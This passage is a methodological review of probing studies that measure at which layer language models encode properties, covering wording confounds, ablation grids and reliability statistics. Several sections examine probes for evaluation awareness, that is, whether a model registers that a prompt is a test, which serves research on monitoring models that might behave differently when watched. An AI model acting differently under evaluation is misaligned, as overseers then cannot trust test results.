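The peak moves eight layers, from 85% of the model's depth to 45%, while peak accuracy rises by only a quarter of a point. Chance could easily produce this change. If one of the probes at layers 9 and 17 is right and the other wrong on 20 of the 400 prompts, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is √20/400, or about 1.1 points.

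An onset, the first layer where accuracy crosses a threshold, is more stable if the accuracy curve is steep at that point. Where accuracy rises by s points per layer, an error of e points moves the onset by about e/s layers. Between layers 3 and 4 of the invented curve, an error of half a point moves it by less than a tenth of a layer. But any unintended cue that is readable in the early layers will make the onset earlier.

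*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) tests how much the choice of layer affects accuracy by choosing the best of 12 layers on two thirds of the data and measuring accuracy on the remaining third. The average accuracy was only 0.001 to 0.019 below the peak, depending on the task, so a researcher can miss the best layer and still report nearly the right accuracy.

### Does the peak move as models grow?

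For each of 11 models, Manek found the peak layer, where a difference-of-means direction best separated test prompts from ordinary use. His claim about depth relies entirely on these peaks.

| Model | Depth of peak | AUROC at peak |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 33% | 0.711 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 96% | 0.791 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 97% | 0.792 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56% | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.1% | 0.754 |
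| Qwen 2.5 32B | 3.1% | 0.730 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.5% | 0.756 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 97.6% | 0.660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 30.4% | 0.586 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.5% | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 0.694 |

Manek concludes that the peak moves from late to early layers as Qwen and Gemma models get larger. He contrasts them with Llama, whose peaks are both in the middle layers.

Noël resampled the items and recalculated the peaks. The peak layer moved across 26% of the network at the median and up to 83%, and the number of different layers that ranked first ranged from 1 to 11. He concludes that depth may shift with model size but that these peaks can't establish it. He contrasts their instability with peak AUROC, which he says varies only from 0.675 to 0.873. That range is wide, and its upper end is Manek's published score for the smallest Llama model, so it probably reflects differences between models rather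 than stability under resampling.

Noël's figures weaken Manek's claim but don't refute it. A range of 83% could nearly explain a jump from 97% to 2%, but a range of 26% could not, so it matters which models have the unstable peaks. Noël singles out Qwen2.5-7B, whose peak moved across more than a third of the layers.

The trend is also weak at face value. Among the six Qwen models, the rank correlation between size and depth is −0.54. Six models in random order would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 30% of the time.

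Vocabulary is a likelier explanation for the earliest peaks than Manek's suggestion that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt. Manek numbers layers from 1 and uses the activation that enters each layer, so the peak at layer 1 in the 48-layer Qwen 14B model comes before any attention. Each token's vector there depends only on that token, so averaging a probe's score over these vectors amounts to a weighted word count, which can't capture a property of the whole prompt. Noël also found that a classifier using only word counts could separate the two classes of scoring prompts almost perfectly.

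Truth probes show no such shift in the same model family. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports that the best layer for a truth probe was 64–80% of the way through the network at all seven sizes of Qwen2.5. This doesn't directly contradict Manek, because truth is a different concept and these probes were trained on labelled examples. But it is evidence against a general tendency for information to be most readable at earlier layers in larger Qwen models.

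### How wording makes a property look early

A cue in the wording can make a property seem readable almost from the start of the network. Kwon demonstrated this deliberately with a probe for whether a sender wanted recognition or criticism. When the two intents came with distinctive vocabulary, the probe's accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B was 1.00 at every layer tested, including layer 6 of 36. In the main experiment, which used varied phrasings and tested the probe on new ones, accuracy was 0.74 at layer 6, 0.94 at layer 18 and 1.00 at layer 24.

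Among these layers, a threshold of 0.9 puts the onset at layer 6 with the leaked prompts and layer 18 without the leak. With Reblitz-Richardson's threshold of 0.6, the onset is layer 6 in both cases, so the leak has no effect on the measured onset.

Kwon's leaked version used distinctive vocabulary and also dropped the test on new phrasings, so the comparison doesn't measure how much of the layer 6 score came from the vocabulary alone. Even well-matched prompts might have scored higher at that layer if the probe had already seen their phrasings in training.

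Jayabahu makes a cleaner comparison in Gemma-2-9B, which has 42 layers. When the prompt stated the secret bit, a probe trained on both allies and rivals recovered it perfectly by layer 4. When the model had to infer the bit, the probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUROC of 1.000 by layer 24. Some prompts set the bit to 1 if the first of two queues was longer, and others set it to 1 if the first was shorter, so the probe couldn't get the bit from the lengths alone.

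Jayabahu then used "longer" rules in every training prompt. The probe reached 1.000 at layer 8, where it had been at chance with both kinds of rule. With the rule fixed, the bit depends only on which queue is longer, and that information is available early. Removing this one variation in wording reduced the apparent depth by at least eight layers.

Jayabahu exposed the mistake by applying a frozen probe, trained on "longer" rules, to prompts with the opposite rule. Its AUROC was 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 but 0.939 at layer 28. By layer 28, the activations evidently contained the inferred bit in a form that the probe could use under either rule.

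The bit's two ingredients, which queue is longer and the direction of the rule, were both perfectly readable at layers 8 and 16, but the bit itself was not. A study of depth must therefore distinguish between a concept and the information the model uses to work it out. The delay is good evidence that the deeper probe doesn't just copy a word from the prompt, although this experiment covers only one model and one kind of comparison.

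### A probe that transfers only at some depths

The depth at which a probe works can also depend on the wording of the test prompts. For example, Jayabahu tested probes for honest and deceptive instructions, each on a pair of wordings left out of training. Four of the five pairs contain telltale contrasts such as "correct" and "wrong". The wordings in the fifth pair contain no negation or similar contrast and differ only in how they assign answers to bits. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma-2-9B.

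| Held-out wording | Layer 8 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 | Layer 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the four with a telltale contrast | 0.969 | 0.825 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.942 |
| The one without | 0.404 | 0.501 | 0.991 | 0.974 | 0.867 |

A researcher who tested only the first four wordings would report that the instruction is readable by layer 8, but the fifth wording would change that to layer 24. The gap between the best and worst wording narrows from 0.596 at layer 8 to 0.009 at layer 24, then widens to 0.133 at the last layer.

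Jayabahu suspected that the early probes relied on the telltale words, and predicted that probes trained on a single wording with a telltale contrast would fail on a wording without one. At layer 8, the mean AUROC was 0.948 when both the training and test wordings had a telltale contrast, but 0.497, about chance, when only the training wording had one. This matches the prediction, although other differences between the wordings could produce the same pattern.

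By layer 20 in Gemma, every probe trained on one wording had recovered to score above 0.96 on every other wording. At every depth tested in Llama-3.1-8B, the probes still averaged only 0.53 to 0.75 on the wording without the contrast, so a middle layer is not a safe choice in every model.

In Llama, Jayabahu's 14 rewordings of the rule about rivals moved activations on rival trials by an average of 7.5% of their length at layer 4, compared with 36% at the last layer. Because early activations moved less, the Gemma probes' failures at shallow depth are better explained by the features the probes had learned than by how far rewording moved the activations.

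### The choice of context around a word

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) measured depth for the same words in different contexts. They trained linear probes to predict 58 properties of English words, such as frequency and emotional tone, from the activations of ten models. They took each word's activations from the word alone, from the question "What is the meaning of the word [word]?", or from an average over 50 natural sentences containing the word.

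The curves for isolated words peaked later and more sharply. With either kind of context, the curves were flatter and stayed at 80–90% of their maximum through much of the network. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of model. The question differs from the isolated word in far more than its grammar, so this comparison doesn't test the effect of sentence mood.

The order of the properties was more stable than their exact depth. Word frequency tended to be readable earlier than emotional tone or concreteness. To compare the order across models, Tikhomirova and Wulff used the centre of mass of each curve:

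centre of mass = Σ(depth × gain) / Σ(gain)

The gain at a layer is how far the probe's score exceeds its lowest score at any layer, after correcting for the score a probe can reach with shuffled labels. With activations averaged over natural sentences, the rank correlation between any two models' orderings was above 0.30, and some correlations between models of the same architecture were above 0.70. This supports cautious claims that one property becomes readable before another, provided both are measured the same way.

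The centre of mass also avoids the jump in the invented example. It is layer 12.13 both before and after the half-point change when computed from the raw accuracies. However, an early cue can still shift it to an earlier layer, and a broad plateau puts it near the middle of that plateau even if no layer there is special.

### Where a property is readable and where it has an effect

Even a reliable peak doesn't identify the layer at which the model uses a property. In Kwon's experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, the sender's intent was perfectly readable at layer 24, but adding the intent direction there hardly changed the replies. 67% respected a wish for recognition, compared with 65% without the intervention. At layer 28, the same intervention raised the share to 100%. Kwon acknowledges that many properties may be readable at a layer where adding their direction has little effect, including properties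 that models act on normally.

Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, report a larger gap for something a model has to infer from style. They had Llama-3.3-70B play both sides of 28 conversations about research plans, with speakers who ranged from a school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. Probes for the partner's level of expertise peaked at an accuracy of 0.79 at layer 8 of 80 and fell to near chance (0.25) by layer 40. A classifier using only surface features scored 0.32.

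To find where information about a participant's expertise affects later computation, the researchers took pairs of conversations that differed in that expertise. At a chosen layer, they added the difference between the two conversations' activations to one of them, then measured how far a probe's output at the end of the network moved toward the other conversation's value. On a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (complete movement), the score was 0.01 at layer 8, 0.86 at layer 36 and above 0.90 from layer 40.

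Part of this rise follows from the method. If x is the activation in one conversation and y the activation in the other, adding the difference y − x to x gives y. An intervention just before the measurement will therefore produce almost complete movement for any property. The control can't test for this, because adding a random vector of the same length doesn't turn x into y.

The tiny effect at layer 8 is more informative, but it doesn't show that the model doesn't use early information about expertise. If the intervention leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, later layers can get the original information from them again. Okamoto and Sarti also caution that their sample is too small to identify the exact peak. Their result is best taken as a reason not to choose a layer for intervention by probe accuracy alone.

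### Politeness and sentence mood

No published study appears to measure depth while varying only politeness or sentence mood. The available evidence concerns models' answers. For example, in *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) rewrote 50 multiple-choice questions in five tones and gave them to ChatGPT-4o. Accuracy was 80.8% with very polite prompts and 84.8% with very rude ones. The four-point difference equals two of the 50 questions, and it doesn't show whether tone affected early layers, late layers or only the choice of answer.

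Mehta and colleagues also describe earlier work by Zarra and Chiheb on how politeness affects attention in DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters. According to Mehta and colleagues, this work also concerns output quality but doesn't measure depth.

Changing a prompt's grammatical mood could plausibly change the measured depth, but this effect hasn't been measured. If mood correlates with the label, a probe can detect it from punctuation in the first layers, making the content seem readable earlier than it is. Using the same mix of moods in both classes would remove that shortcut. A change of mood might still shift the depth at which the content itself becomes readable, but the direction and size of the shift are hard to predict.

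### How to report a depth

A claim about depth needs the whole accuracy curve. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) is a good example. It reports the onset, the first layer at which a probe predicts the correct answer to a coding task, along with accuracy at other layers and a bootstrap estimate of uncertainty. The researchers also checked that low accuracy in early layers wasn't due to unfinished training of the probes. The curve matters because an onset means much less when even the best layer is often wrong, and best-layer accuracy ranged from 44.3% to 97.9% across the paper's combinations of model and task.

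When researchers report a peak layer, they should also report how often each layer ranks first when they resample the data, as Noël recommends. Reporting a range of layers can serve the same purpose. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a range for one property that covers the entire network, and states that the property's peak is not a claim about depth.

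*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) gives a useful rule for choosing the range. It defines a plateau as the best point on a curve plus every point that falls below it by no more than one standard error of the difference between the two. The paper applies this rule to a probe setting, but it works equally well for layers. On the invented curve, with a standard error of 1.1 points for every comparison, the plateau is layers 8 to 17 both before and after the change.

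Resampling test prompts can't show how much a measured depth depends on wording, because it keeps the wording and the trained probe the same. Jayabahu's final-layer probe of the instruction had an AUROC of 0.965 in one run, with a 95% interval of 0.948 to 0.978. Two larger runs gave 0.849 and 0.897, both well below that interval. To measure the effect of wording, researchers need to repeat the measurement with several wordings, train new probes each time, and publish the curve for every wording rather than only an average. If the onset is layer 8 for four wordings and layer 24 for the fifth, the average is about layer 11, which is not the onset for any of them.

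## Designing a grid that separates style from content

If content and wording change together, even a perfect probe result is ambiguous. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes at a layer 80% of the way through the network separated deduction, generalisation from examples and inference to the best explanation with 100% accuracy. A permutation test, which repeats the analysis with shuffled labels, gave p < 0.0002. The paper attributes the separation entirely to the format of the tasks. The permutation test couldn't identify format as the cause, because it only shows that the probe found some difference between the classes.

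An ablation grid avoids the problem by including every combination of content and wording, so a researcher can change one while keeping the other fixed.

### Building the grid

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents a concrete concept at an earlier layer than an abstract one. The concrete concept is a tool and the abstract one is an injustice. The researcher suspects that sentence mood and politeness also affect the layer, so the grid has three factors with two levels each, which makes eight cells. These are the instructions for the concrete concept:

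| Mood | Without "please" | With "please" |
|---|---|---|
| Command | State whether the passage mentions a tool. | Please state whether the passage mentions a tool. |
| Question | Does the passage mention a tool? | Please, does the passage mention a tool? |

The instructions for the abstract concept replace "a tool" with "an injustice". The same passages follow all eight instructions. Some mention a tool, some an injustice, some both and some neither. In each cell, the researcher trains probes on the passage's tokens to separate passages that contain the concept from those that don't. Both classes have the same instruction, so the probes can't use it to tell them apart. The passage comes last, so the prompts also have matched endings, as Kwon's did.

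Each added factor multiplies the number of cells. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh studied language models' answers to survey questions with a grid of 2,592 cells, built from choices such as persona, framing and number of examples. For a probing study, it makes sense to start with the features of wording most likely to vary with content in its own prompts.

The next step is to match the prompts' lengths, preferably in tokens. "Please" pushes the passage to a later position, and the questions are shorter than the commands. The researcher can pad the shorter instructions with a neutral phrase such as "in the text below". Some prompts should also have a meaningless filler word where "please" would be, to separate the effect of courtesy from the effect of an extra word.

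Each cell then needs several wordings. "Indicate whether there is a tool in the passage" belongs in the same cell as "State whether the passage mentions a tool." When training a probe to work across wordings, the researcher should hold out entire wordings, as Kwon did, and also test on new passages.

### Calculating the effects

The table gives invented results, with the first layer at which the probe reaches a chosen accuracy in each cell.

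| Instruction | Concrete concept | Abstract concept |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 10 | 12 |
| Command with "please" | 11 | 13 |
| Question | 14 | 16 |
| Question with "please" | 15 | 17 |

To find the effect of content, the researcher subtracts the concrete result from the abstract one in each row. The difference is always 2 layers. Changing a command to a question adds 4 layers, with or without "please" and whichever concept the instruction names. Including "please" always adds 1 layer.

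A study without a grid might have used plain commands for the concrete concept and polite questions for the abstract one. It would have found that the concrete concept becomes readable at layer 10 and the abstract one at layer 17, and reported a difference of 7 layers, although only 2 of those are due to content.

Suppose the last cell is 21 instead of 17. "Please" still adds 1 layer to commands about either concept and to questions about the concrete concept, but it adds 5 to questions about the abstract concept. This interaction raises the average effects to 3 layers for content, 5 for mood and 2 for politeness. None of these averages matches any single comparison in the table, so the researcher should report the individual cells.

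A smaller design would start with the plain command about a tool and change one factor at a time, which needs only four cells, with results of 10, 12, 14 and 11. Adding the three effects to 10 gives a prediction of 17 for a polite question about injustice, and the researcher would not learn that the real value was 21. The estimates would also be noisier, because each would come from one difference instead of four.

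### A two-by-two test of evaluation awareness

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, used a small grid to test probes for evaluation awareness. The grid varies context (whether a prompt tests the model or comes from ordinary use) and format (a rigid benchmark layout, such as multiple choice, or free conversational text).

She trained linear probes on activations at the last token in Llama-3.1-8B. For an ordinary probe, like those in earlier studies, she used only benchmark questions and user messages, so context and format varied together. For a balanced probe, she used all four cells. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluations at layer 24.

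| Context and format | Source | Ordinary probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark | MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Test, conversational | MuTual dialogues | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Ordinary use, conversational | ShareGPT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary use, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The calculation from the invented grid also applies here. For the ordinary probe, changing the format from conversational to benchmark raises the percentage by an average of 97 points, while changing the context from ordinary use to test raises it by 2. For the balanced probe, format accounts for 3 points and context for 96. The ordinary probe was evidently detecting the benchmark format.

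Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the user messages in a formal, impersonal tone without a benchmark layout. The ordinary probe classified about 0% of the rewrites as evaluations, compared with 0% of the original messages. Formal tone therefore barely changed the probe's decisions, but it may have changed the scores behind them, which can move a long way towards "evaluation" without crossing the cut-off.

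When DeepSeek-V3 converted user messages into benchmark questions, it sometimes filled in the answers. The ordinary probe classified 55–70% of these multiple-choice versions as evaluations, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers. The answers had hidden much of the effect of format, so researchers who use a model to fill in a grid need to check what it writes.

### When the source of a prompt goes with its label

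The grid doesn't establish that the balanced probe recovered a genuine context signal, which is how Nayan and colleagues interpret its success. The two ordinary-use cells are the only ones from ShareGPT, so a probe that recognised the subjects ShareGPT users tend to ask about could do just as well. Devbunova tested the balanced probe on a random fifth of the prompts, which came from the same sources as the training data, so this test can't separate source from context.

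Prompt length also correlates with the label. Devbunova matched length only between the two cells used to train the ordinary probe, by dividing the benchmark questions into 30 bins by number of characters and sampling the same number of ShareGPT messages for each bin. This rules out length as an explanation for the ordinary probe's behaviour. But the MuTual prompts are shorter than the ShareGPT messages, and the rewritten ShareGPT prompts are slightly longer than the benchmark questions. Tests therefore tend to be shorter than prompts from ordinary use in both formats, and the balanced probe could have used this difference.

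Its perfect score on MuTual is suspicious for another reason. These prompts contain only the first turn of a dialogue, with little to suggest a test. The label is based on where the text came from, but a model can represent a prompt as evaluation only if the text itself suggests one.

Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks that neither probe was trained on. The correct label was "evaluation", though a model might reasonably not recognise these prompts as tests, because harmful requests in the benchmarks can look like real ones. Both probes classified every prompt as ordinary use.

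A better test would be to draw each cell from several datasets and hold out entire datasets. Alternatively, the researcher could write all four versions of each prompt from the same task. Noël kept his task texts fixed in this way, but he then had to state the context in words in the wrappers.

The prompts used to test a probe need the same care as those used to train it. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026), the training pairs contrast openings with almost the same grammar and length, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". But the test set contrasts real conversations from WildChat with prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark. The probes' best AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models, but some of that performance could come from differences between the two datasets.

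### Fillers in place of meaningful words

In the invented grid, "please" delayed the appearance of the concrete concept from layer 10 to layer 11. Suppose the researcher replaces "please" with a made-up word, as in "Blicket state whether the passage mentions a tool." If the concept still appears at layer 11, an extra word is enough to explain the delay. If it appears at layer 10, something about "please" itself matters. If it appears at layer 13, the made-up word has disrupted the model more than "please" did and isn't a neutral baseline.

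The last outcome is realistic, because in experiments by Shimgekar and colleagues, "banana" at the end of a question affected wording-sensitive features more than "please" did. An ordinary word such as "today" would disrupt the sentence less but would add meaning. The safest approach is to try several fillers, each the same number of tokens as "please", and report every result.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used a filler to study negation. They wrote 625 pairs of harmful and safe statements, each pair a statement and its negation, then made a second version that replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". "This group is not inferior" would become "This group is ttt inferior." The word "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so its presence alone barely predicts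 the label.

They used Burns and colleagues' label-free method, with "Yes" or "No" after each statement. To detect contradictions, they calculated

contradiction index = p(safe, Yes) × p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) × p(harmful, No)

where each p is the probability that the probe assigns to that statement and answer. If the probe gives 0.92 to the safe statement with "Yes" and 0.14 to the harmful one, and the "No" probabilities are 0.08 and 0.86, the index is 0.198. If it gives 0.85 and 0.88, accepting both statements, the index rises to 0.766.

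In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the index differed by an average of 0.322 between the versions with "not" and those with "ttt". It differed by only 0.073 between the negated pairs and a mixed dataset that also included rephrased opposites. Sadiekh and colleagues conclude that their measures respond to meaning rather than surface patterns.

The result is good evidence that an extra token in the right position isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that the probe responds to negation, since "ttt" also makes the sentence ungrammatical, and a model may process the whole sentence differently as a result. The analysis covers only models that reached an accuracy of at least 0.625 in some group of layers, which favours models with a signal to lose. The choice of filler also affected the results, although less in larger models.

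Removing "please" or replacing it with a filler leaves the question about the passage unchanged, so a probe for tools should give similar results for all three versions of the prompt. The prediction for "not" is the opposite, because removing it reverses a statement and should change the output of a probe for that statement's meaning.

### Why one wording per cell is too few

A researcher who tests one polite wording and one blunt wording on 10,000 passages will compare those two wordings very precisely but learn little about politeness, because each is only one of many possible polite or blunt wordings.

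Clark (1973) named this mistake in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Psychologists who compared two kinds of words would test some words of each kind on a sample of people, then calculate whether the difference was likely to hold for new people. They treated the words as fixed, as if no others existed. But they wanted to draw conclusions about the language, so they also needed to know whether the difference would hold for new words.

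Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, tests that treated only the people or only the language as a sample gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended, so a test with an intended false positive rate of 5% would have an actual rate of at least 50%.

Raaijmakers and colleagues, in a reply to Clark, argued that carefully matching and counterbalancing the materials greatly reduces the bias (summarised in a presentation by Schuurman, 2011). For probes, using the same passages in every cell keeps differences between passages from affecting comparisons between cells, but testing a single instruction still doesn't show whether the result holds for other instructions.

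Suppose the measured layer varies between equally polite wordings with a standard deviation of 1.5 layers. With one wording per cell, the standard error of the difference between two cells is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 layers, even with unlimited passages. In the eight-cell grid, each effect is an average of four differences, which reduces the standard error to about 1.1 layers, still larger than the 1-layer effect of "please". With nine wordings per cell, the standard error falls to about 0.35. These figures assume that the researcher writes the wordings in each cell independently. Adding "please" to the same base sentences would usually make the comparison more precise.

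The same mistake occurs in tests of what models can do. *Can We Count on LLMs?* found that seemingly trivial changes to the wording of a counting task changed GPT-4's accuracy by far more than sampling error could explain. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) extends the argument to single replies, which may not be typical of what a model writes for a prompt. This variation affects probes that read sampled replies, but not probes that read a fixed prompt, because a fixed prompt produces essentially the same activations each time.

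Testing several wordings doesn't show that a result holds for others if the analysis treats those wordings as the only ones. *AfriSyCo* (2026), a study of how models respond to suggestions of a false answer, repeated a two-by-two design in three styles of prompt and averaged the results over 1,415 observations. *AfriSyCo* states that its uncertainty estimates don't cover unseen wordings. Three styles would be too few to estimate the uncertainty from unseen wordings well.

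Wordings can be treated as a sample only if they all measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, reasoning level and scoring method. Jayabahu's hint and strict order to lie would not qualify as variants of one instruction. The researcher chose mood and politeness to measure their effects, so only the choice of wording within each cell should be treated as random variation.

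### How many wordings are enough

The answer depends on what the researcher wants to compare. For comparisons between models, Noël uses a formula from generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that separates the sources of variation in a measurement:

reliability = V(m) / [V(m) + V(mw)/k + V(mi)/n + V(r)/(kn)]

V(m) is the variance between models' true average scores. V(mw) measures how much the differences between models change with the wording, and V(mi) measures how much they change with the items used for scoring. V(r) is the remaining variance. The researcher averages over k wordings and n blocks of items. A reliability of 1 means the measured differences between models are all real, and 0 means none are.

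Suppose V(m) is 1, V(mw) is 4, V(mi) is 0.3 and V(r) is 0. With one wording and one block of items, the reliability is 1/(1 + 4 + 0.3), or 0.19. With one wording and unlimited items, the 0.3 drops out, but the reliability rises only to 0.20. With 16 wordings and one block of items, the 4 shrinks to 0.25 and the reliability rises to 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.3), or 0.65. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take 23 wordings with four blocks of items, or 16 wordings with unlimited items.

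The formula leaves out the effect of a wording that raises every model's score equally, because that effect doesn't change the differences between models. It would matter to a researcher reporting one model's absolute score. A researcher can also use the formula to rank concepts by the layer at which they become readable, replacing the variance between models with the variance between concepts.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the same theory to benchmarks, uses a more concrete measure, the smallest difference between two models that a researcher can reliably detect. This is about 1.96 × √(2E), where E is the sum of the last three terms in the denominator. In the example, it is 5.7 with one wording and one block of items, although the standard deviation between models is only 1. Sixteen wordings reduce it to 2.1.

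Noël estimates that about nine wrappers would give a reliability of 0.80 for probes of evaluation awareness, assuming that models differ as much as their published scores suggest. The published scores for his four Qwen2.5 models have a range of 0.102, but after he averaged over his 36 wrappers, the range was only 0.023. With the variance he measured between these models, reliability would level off at 0.541 no matter how many wrappers were used, because the differences between models also depend on the scoring items.

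The estimate also depends on how the researcher counts wrappers. Noël's 36 wrappers reuse the same twelve framings, so they aren't 36 independent samples. Treating them as independent gives a reliability of 0.629 for his full design. Accounting for the repeated framings lowers that to 0.257 and raises the requirement from about nine wrappers to 56 evaluation framings.

On the four OLMo-2 models, whose average scores differ more, the formula gives ten wrappers without any assumption about published scores. This is encouraging, but *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that the variance between systems is hard to estimate from only a few systems, however many items each one answers. Nine or ten wrappers is therefore a reasonable starting point for a pilot study, which can estimate the variances for its own models and concept.

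### Combinations that nobody would write

Some cells are hard to fill with natural prompts. "Please, does the passage mention a tool?" is grammatical, but few people would write it. "Could you please tell me whether the passage mentions a tool?" sounds better but adds a second politeness marker, so a researcher could not tell whether a difference came from "please" or from "could you". If the researcher keeps the awkward version, its oddness may affect the model more than its politeness does.

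*AfriSyCo* illustrates this trade-off. Its two-by-two experiment used English follow-up prompts around questions in African languages to control its factors more tightly. The paper acknowledges that this design doesn't test whether the wordings are equivalent for speakers of those languages. Another experiment used follow-ups in the questions' own languages, but its conditions differ in several ways. One presents a false answer as correct, while another attributes it to a previous reply and asks the model to verify it, so a difference in results between them can't be attributed to assertiveness alone.

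Sometimes it is best to leave a cell out of the grid. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied whether a model distinguishes paper gains and losses from realised ones. It tested a frozen direction on 40 pairs of prompts written by DeepSeek. This set omitted the cells with neutral outcomes because early attempts to generate them produced ambiguous wording.

Omitting a cell limits what a researcher can conclude. Without the polite question about injustice, a researcher using the invented grid would miss the interaction, just as with the four-cell design. A researcher who can't write that prompt naturally could drop "please" from every prompt and report a complete grid of content and mood, or keep the seven cells and state that they didn't test the interaction of all three factors.

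## Checks on a finished probe and how they fail

Researchers often have to judge a probe whose training prompts they can't change, for example when they read a published result. Several checks need only the probe, its activations and perhaps a few more runs of the model. Each rules out one explanation for a high score, but most can't separate the effects of wording from those of content.

### Control tasks and shuffled labels

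A probe with thousands of weights can score well by memorising. For example, a probe that predicts each word's part of speech could detect something that nouns have in common, or it could learn separately that "table" is a noun, "river" is a noun, and so on. The same words appear in the test sentences, so memorising them would work there too.

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher gives every distinct word a random label, in the same proportions as the real labels, and trains a second probe to predict these labels. "Table" might always count as an adjective and "river" always as a verb. The labels follow no rule, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising. The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

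selectivity = score on the real task − score on the control task

A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so memorising could explain most of its success. Memorising is a poor explanation if the same probe scores only 40% on random labels, which gives a selectivity of 55 points.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, used selectivity to track 12 linguistic properties through the training of two Pythia models. For properties of word pairs, they assigned a random label to each pair rather than to each word. The control task tests only for the kind of memorisation it was designed to detect, so a researcher has to decide in advance what a probe might be memorising.

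Selectivity can't reveal a confound between wording and content. For example, a probe that detects only sentence mood scores 100% when every moral prompt is a question and every other prompt is a command. For the control task, the researcher gives each topic, such as lying or boiling water, a random label. If the probe can't memorise the topics, it scores about 50% on this task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, is about 50 points. A probe that detected moral content would have the same selectivity, because the random labels are unrelated to both content and mood.

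Shuffling the labels of whole prompts has the same limitation, because it breaks the labels' link to wording as well as to content.

### Word counts as a baseline

A surface baseline is a classifier that receives only the words or the length of each prompt. Noël built one from the counts of 725 words in the 400 prompts he used to score probes for evaluation awareness. It had an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out prompts. Length alone gave 0.595, and word counts with shuffled labels averaged 0.515.

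The most informative words explain the high score. "Choice" and "would" indicate a test because the tests in this set are multiple-choice questions. "Write" and "message" indicate ordinary use because the ordinary-use prompts are real users' requests.

This result shows that the test set is weak, because a probe could rank these prompts well by their format. A high score is therefore little evidence that a model represents that it is being tested. But the result doesn't show that the probe relies on format. Suppose every dangerous request in a test set contains the word "bomb" and no safe request does. A word counter would classify the requests perfectly, and so would a person who understood them. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs safe requests that contain the word and dangerous ones that don't.

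Requiring the probe to beat this baseline would also be unfair, because Noël trained his word counter on labelled prompts from the scoring set but derived his directions from other prompts, without using those labels.

A low-scoring baseline doesn't clear a probe either, because word counts can miss a difference in grammar, as they did in Kwon's main experiment.

### Directions with no content

A difference-of-means direction involves no training, so memorising is not the main worry. Noël therefore adapted the control task to ask how well a meaningless direction would score. Manek had built his directions from 204 questions, each in two versions with different answers. Noël kept the same activations and the same scoring method, but reversed the difference within each pair at random:

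d = (1/204) × Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two versions of question i, and sᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The random signs erase the information about which version was the positive one.

On four Qwen2.5 models, these meaningless directions averaged between 70% and 116% of the scores that Manek published. For the 7-billion-parameter model, Manek published a score of 0.190, measured as the distance between AUROC and 0.5. The directions averaged 0.220 with one of the two prompt formats in Manek's released code and 0.203 with the other.

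The code doesn't record which format produced the published results. The smallest model's published score of 0.211 is about two standard deviations above the scores of the meaningless directions under one format, but 0.18 standard deviations above them under the other. No model's score was at least two standard deviations above them under both formats.

It may seem odd that a meaningless direction scores so well in a space of thousands of dimensions. Let δ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes in the test set, and V the total variance of the activations within a class. Along a random direction in n dimensions, the squared gap between the classes averages |δ|²/n. The variance along that direction averages V/n. Dividing one by the other gives

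squared gap / variance ≈ |δ|² / V

The number of dimensions cancels out of the ratio, so a random direction can separate the classes somewhat whenever they differ a lot overall, as multiple-choice questions and chat messages do. From this ratio, Noël predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, close to the 0.599 he measured. The usual statistic takes the best score from 24 or more layers, which raises the result further.

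If a probe scores no higher than a meaningless direction, this test can't distinguish it from an empty probe, but as Noël points out, that doesn't prove the probe is empty. On his second concept, refusal, AUROC was already close to 1, so a good probe had hardly any room to do better than a meaningless one.

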